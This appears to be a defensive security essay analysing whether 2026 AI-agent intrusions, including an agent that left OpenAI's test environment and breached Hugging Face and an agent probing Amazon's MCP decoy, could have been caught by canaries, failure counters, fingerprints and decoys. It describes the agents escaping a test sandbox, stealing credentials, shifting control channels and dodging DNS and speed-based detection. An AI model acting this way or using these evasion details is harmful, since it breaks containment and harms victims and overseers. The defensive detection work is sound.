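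Hugging Face's monitoring system looks for anomalies in security telemetry and uses a language model to separate likely attacks from daily noise. It flagged the compromise by correlating several signals, much as BotHunter required more than one sign of infection before reporting a machine. Hugging Face doesn't say what the signals were, so they could have been failed connections, unusual use of a key or something specific to its own systems.

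The company later changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that people may have reacted too slowly to at least one alert. Recorded activity was highest on Saturday and Sunday, July 11 and 12.

### What 17,600 actions would have looked like to the victim

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, the most quoted figure from this case, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. The company's sensors had not caught most of them. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed the actions from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox. The sandbox was an outside service for running programs, which the agent had used as its base. HiddenLayer adds that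 the reconstruction also drew on Hugging Face's logs.

An ordinary victim would not have the agent's logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day, which helps to estimate how much of the activity Hugging Face could have recorded by itself:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up control |
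| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving into clusters and other parts of the network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code systems |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

Hugging Face says the agent spent about two and a half days inside its systems, which puts the entry early on July 11, counting back from the last action. The 4,914 actions of the first two days, 28% of the total, would then have happened before there was anything to detect inside the network, though some of the reconnaissance may have reached the company's public website. Even after July 11, Hugging Face's sensors had nothing to record when the agent edited a script on the outside sandbox.

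The gap also limits what the company can rule out. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs under review doesn't prove that nothing left the environment.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, but a failed action need not be a failed connection. It could be a faulty command, a guess at a file that doesn't exist or a refused request to a cloud provider. The threshold random walk would count failures only on first contact with a new address, and nobody has published how many of the failures were of that kind. The detector might still have fired when the agent explored the internal network.

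Counting refused cloud calls per credential could also have worked, since the agent stole cloud credentials and moving often between short-lived sandboxes would not have reset the count. Fortune also mentions the DryRun option, which asks a service to simulate an action without carrying it out. Amazon's server rental service returns a distinctive error for such a request even if the caller has permission. If the agent sent its DryRun requests there, the defender could have searched the cloud log for that error, though deployment tools also cause it.

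The agent received orders and sent results through public web services, and it moved this control channel from place to place. A blocklist of known control servers would therefore have helped little, and BotMiner ignores popular services. A more promising rule would list the outside services that each data-processing machine normally contacts and flag any new one. These machines do a narrow job, so the list should be short.

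*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) mentions two other behaviors that a network sensor might see. The agent used Tailscale, an ordinary product for building private networks, to help move data out. It also wrote an address directly into its code when name lookups caused trouble. DNS records would not show that connection, but a sensor that compares connections with lookups could flag an address that no lookup had returned. Both signs are more useful on a server than on a developer's laptop, where Tailscale may be part of someone's daily work.

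Hugging Face doesn't mention any canary credentials. Canaries would have had a good chance of catching the agent, because it harvested credentials and then used them to move further. The closest test is Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, which ran the ARTEX attack framework 59 times in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a canary, most of them within five minutes. Even with no misses in 59 independent runs, the true miss rate could be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level. Tracebit sells canaries, so it has a commercial interest in the result. An attacker in a larger network might also find enough real keys before touching a canary.

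None of these techniques would have identified the model behind the intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 without knowing that its own models were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

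### Attackers who left their own files exposed

Unit 42 also had access to records that a victim would not have. Drakon Systems' *When the Attacker Runs an Agent* (2026) summarises Unit 42's report of July 30, 2026, about a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan. The attacker connected a language model to an agent framework, which then listed targets, collected attack tools and started attacks while a person supervised. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also written for Unit 42, describes further campaigns in which agents used standard tools on several platforms and left distinctive traces.

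Unit 42 could identify Hermes Agent and DeepSeek in one campaign because the attacker had exposed session logs and configuration files. A harness's configuration specifies which model service to contact, so it normally includes the model's name. Its session logs can show which commands the model wrote and the output they returned. An investigator with these files doesn't need to guess the harness or model from time limits or writing style.

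The target sees the scans, web requests and logins that the standard tools produce, but it receives neither kind of file. An Nmap scan might have carried Nmap's signature, and an unmodified client might have sent its name in a header, but the public details don't establish either. The victims could have detected an attack from such signs, but they would have had little reason to connect it with DeepSeek.

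OffSeq's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* summarises another Unit 42 investigation, in which AI agents breached a company's network within 10 hours. They used more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. So much activity gives a defender many chances. If each of 50 techniques had an independent 5% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be:

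1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Alerts in one network are seldom independent, since a single missing sensor can hide many techniques. Someone also has to read the alert within those 10 hours. The agents ended by misusing the company's cloud AI service. This misuse might have stood out in the service's usage records if the stolen account had never called it before.

Amazon learned of a separate campaign in much the same way as Unit 42. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon Says Chinese-Nexus Hackers Used Cairn AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks on East Asian universities with Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several agents. The operator left a Cairn server open to anyone on the internet. Amazon's analysts found it on September 10, 2026, two days after the attacks began, and could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output. From these they learned that the operator had supplied a list of addresses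 and a goal but had not chosen each step, which a university's connection log could not have shown.

### The visitor to Amazon's decoy

The AWS case differs because the defender controlled everything the visitor saw. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, published the case on December 3, 2026, along with other findings from MadPot, Amazon's network of decoys. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes the visit to one decoy, which AWS had set up as an MCP server with invented tools that appeared to hand out cloud credentials and run commands.

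1. The visitor asked for the list of tools.
2. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, it had picked out the tool that returned credentials.
3. Within ten seconds, it had tested the fake credentials and opened a second connection over SSH.
4. It then tried to secure lasting access, listed storage and user accounts, and asked for a key to Amazon Bedrock.
5. It tried five ways of moving the decoy's invented data out, switching when one failed.

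The visit lasted 12.7 minutes and included 94 actions, none with a syntax error. AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent. It argued that a person would have needed far longer to understand unfamiliar tools, and a fixed script would not normally know how to use them. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, reports that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second apart and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, coincided with changes of tactic. AWS acknowledged that a carefully written script could be equally fast.

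The choice of tool is weaker evidence than it may seem. An MCP server describes its tools, including the inputs each one needs, in a format that any program can parse. A script could search the descriptions for the word "credentials" and fill in those inputs without understanding the rest. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) gives 348 milliseconds as the time the agent spent reading the descriptions, not choosing a tool, but the server can't separate the two because it records only the gap between its answer and the next request. That gap is short for a language model, since Palisade's test for agents allowed 1.7 seconds. A small, fast model could respond that quickly, but so could a keyword search.

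The pauses fit a model generating a new plan, but they could also be timeouts. A script with five prepared methods might wait 30 or 60 seconds for one transfer to fail before starting the next, which would also put the longest gaps at changes of tactic. AWS could check whether a connection was still open during each pause. If a pause came after a clear error message, a timeout would be a poor explanation.

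The content of the new attempts would be even better evidence. If the first method triggered an error that AWS had invented for the decoy, and the second method was changed to deal with that specific error, the visitor would be very unlikely to be running a prepared script. The published summaries describe the switches but don't include the commands.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* reports that 38% of Telnet and SSH sessions on ordinary decoy systems contained exactly 22 commands and another 29% contained exactly 20. Such repeated totals are typical of fixed scripts. A visit of 94 actions is unusual by comparison, but length alone proves little, since some sessions in the same data ran to more than 25,000 commands. The comparison is also loose because the 94 actions included tool calls and cloud requests.

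The decoy worked regardless of what kind of visitor connected to it. The first contact was already suspicious, and the visitor's test of the fake credentials removed most of the remaining doubt about its intentions. Failure counters had almost no failures to count on a single server. AWS could have recorded the visitor's SSH handshake and the client name it sent over MCP, which might have helped identify the harness, but the published accounts include neither.

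### Speed as a sign of AI

The average pace of AI attacks varies enormously, although AWS, Anthropic and Hugging Face all emphasise speed. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an extreme case in which a victim's cloud log recorded the attack framework making 56 API calls in 141 milliseconds. By contrast, one of the Cairn operations took about 16 hours to perform 148 actions in sequence.

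| Activity | Period | Average time per action |
|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI, one burst of 56 calls | 141 milliseconds | 2.5 milliseconds |
| AWS decoy, 94 actions | 12.7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Hugging Face, about 17,600 actions | 108 hours | 22 seconds |
| Cairn, one operation of 148 actions | About 16 hours | 6.5 minutes |

A rule tuned to the first row would miss the other three. The framework probably sent the burst as a prepared batch, since no model can read 56 results and write 56 new commands in 141 milliseconds. An ordinary script can send a batch the same way. In the Cairn operation, each action took long enough on average for a person to have typed it. The averages don't show bursts or pauses, and they cover different kinds of action, but they don't support a single speed limit that separates agents from everyone else.

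A fast reaction to a stolen key isn't specific to AI either, since the GrokBot script that hrbrmstr caught was about as quick as the visitor to Amazon's decoy.

Sysdig, another security company, set speed aside when it investigated an intrusion from the victim's records. It noted that sophisticated scripts are also fast and run many requests in parallel, and asked instead whether someone had written the commands before the session or during it. The attacker had spread requests across many of Cloudflare's locations, so grouping them by source address would have failed. Sysdig found its evidence in the transcript of commands on a bastion, a machine that controls access to an internal network:

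- The attacker improvised a way to copy out a database without having identified it first.
- A comment about the plan appeared among the commands.
- The commands produced output in a form suited to a program rather than a human reader.
- Values from earlier output appeared in later commands.

The comment is the most specific of these signs, though an operator could tell the agent not to write comments. A person can copy a value from one command to the next, and a script can do so if its programmer expected that value. The signs together are more convincing than any one alone. Checking for them requires a full record of commands, which a company may have for a bastion but seldom for every machine.

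### Cases against techniques

The table compares the four main cases with the older techniques. "Reported" means a published account describes the technique, or something close to it, raising an alarm. "Inferred" means the attacker's known behavior makes the result likely. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Technique | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Unit 42 campaigns | AWS decoy |
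|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet marks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: nothing to see once the visitor was using MCP and SSH |
| Failed connections | Inferred: could have fired during internal mapping | Inferred: could have fired during internal exploration | Unknown | Inferred: nothing to see on one server |
| Client fingerprints | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Login tests | Inferred: could have fired when Claude tried credentials on many services | Inferred: could have fired on unusual use of stolen keys | Inferred: could have fired on misuse of the cloud AI service | Inferred: little to count |
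| Shared behavior | Inferred: visible mainly by comparing targets | Reported: correlated signals raised the alarm, by a related method | Unknown | Inferred: nothing to group |
| Decoys | Inferred: canary credentials could have fired | Inferred: canary credentials could have fired | Inferred: canary credentials could have fired | Reported: the decoy recorded the whole visit |

Only two of the 24 cells are marked "reported", and one of those refers to Hugging Face's own correlation system, which resembles BotHunter but isn't the same method. The canary results depend on a defender having planted credentials where the agent looked. The two inferences for Unit 42 are based on the 10-hour breach and may not apply to its other campaigns.

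Every entry in the client fingerprint row is "unknown", although researchers have tested that technique on agents more thoroughly than most of the others. Victims may have recorded headers and handshakes without publishing them, partly because attackers could learn from a public fingerprint what to change. Such traces do appear in real attacks. Wiz used User-Agent labels and an unusual software build to link the activity in the ARTEX campaign.

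### How the cases came to light

All four cases are public because somebody noticed them, and in three of them most of the evidence of an AI agent came from outside the victim's telemetry. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 because the group used a model on Anthropic's servers. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic would have had nothing to investigate. Hugging Face recovered the agent's logs from an outside service, and the operator eventually came forward, which a criminal would be unlikely to do. Unit 42 identified a model and harness from a careless attacker's files.

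Even the Hugging Face agents may be a poor guide to how criminal agents behave. Elastic notes that the models were running with reduced refusals as part of the test. They were trying to get the test's answers, so their efforts to stay unnoticed may be little help in predicting those of an operator who sells stolen data and expects a police investigation.

The AWS case has a different selection problem, because AWS chose this visit for looking like an agent. According to Antipov, MadPot runs tens of thousands of decoys and records about two billion interactions a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-billion coincidence would happen about twice a day. The low base rate of agents therefore matters more here than it would for a visitor picked at random.

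Noticed cases also make agents look easier to catch than they are. Suppose that half of 100 intrusions are noisy and half are quiet, and that defenders notice 80% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones:

noisy cases noticed = 50 × 0.8 = 40

quiet cases noticed = 50 × 0.1 = 5

noisy share of noticed cases = 40 / 45 = 89%

Someone who studied only the published cases would conclude that nearly nine in ten agents are noisy, when the true share is half. An agent that found one working key, used it from the expected machine and left would probably not appear in those cases. The number of "could have fired" entries in the table therefore can't be used as a detection rate.

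A decoy can sometimes also record the operator's instructions. Faisal reports that one of MadPot's decoys, posing as a server that runs language models, recorded an attacker directing a team of agents to guess passwords and look for flaws. If the attacker was using the decoy as a free model, AWS would have received the instructions, while the organisations whose passwords the agents were guessing would have seen only the failed logins.
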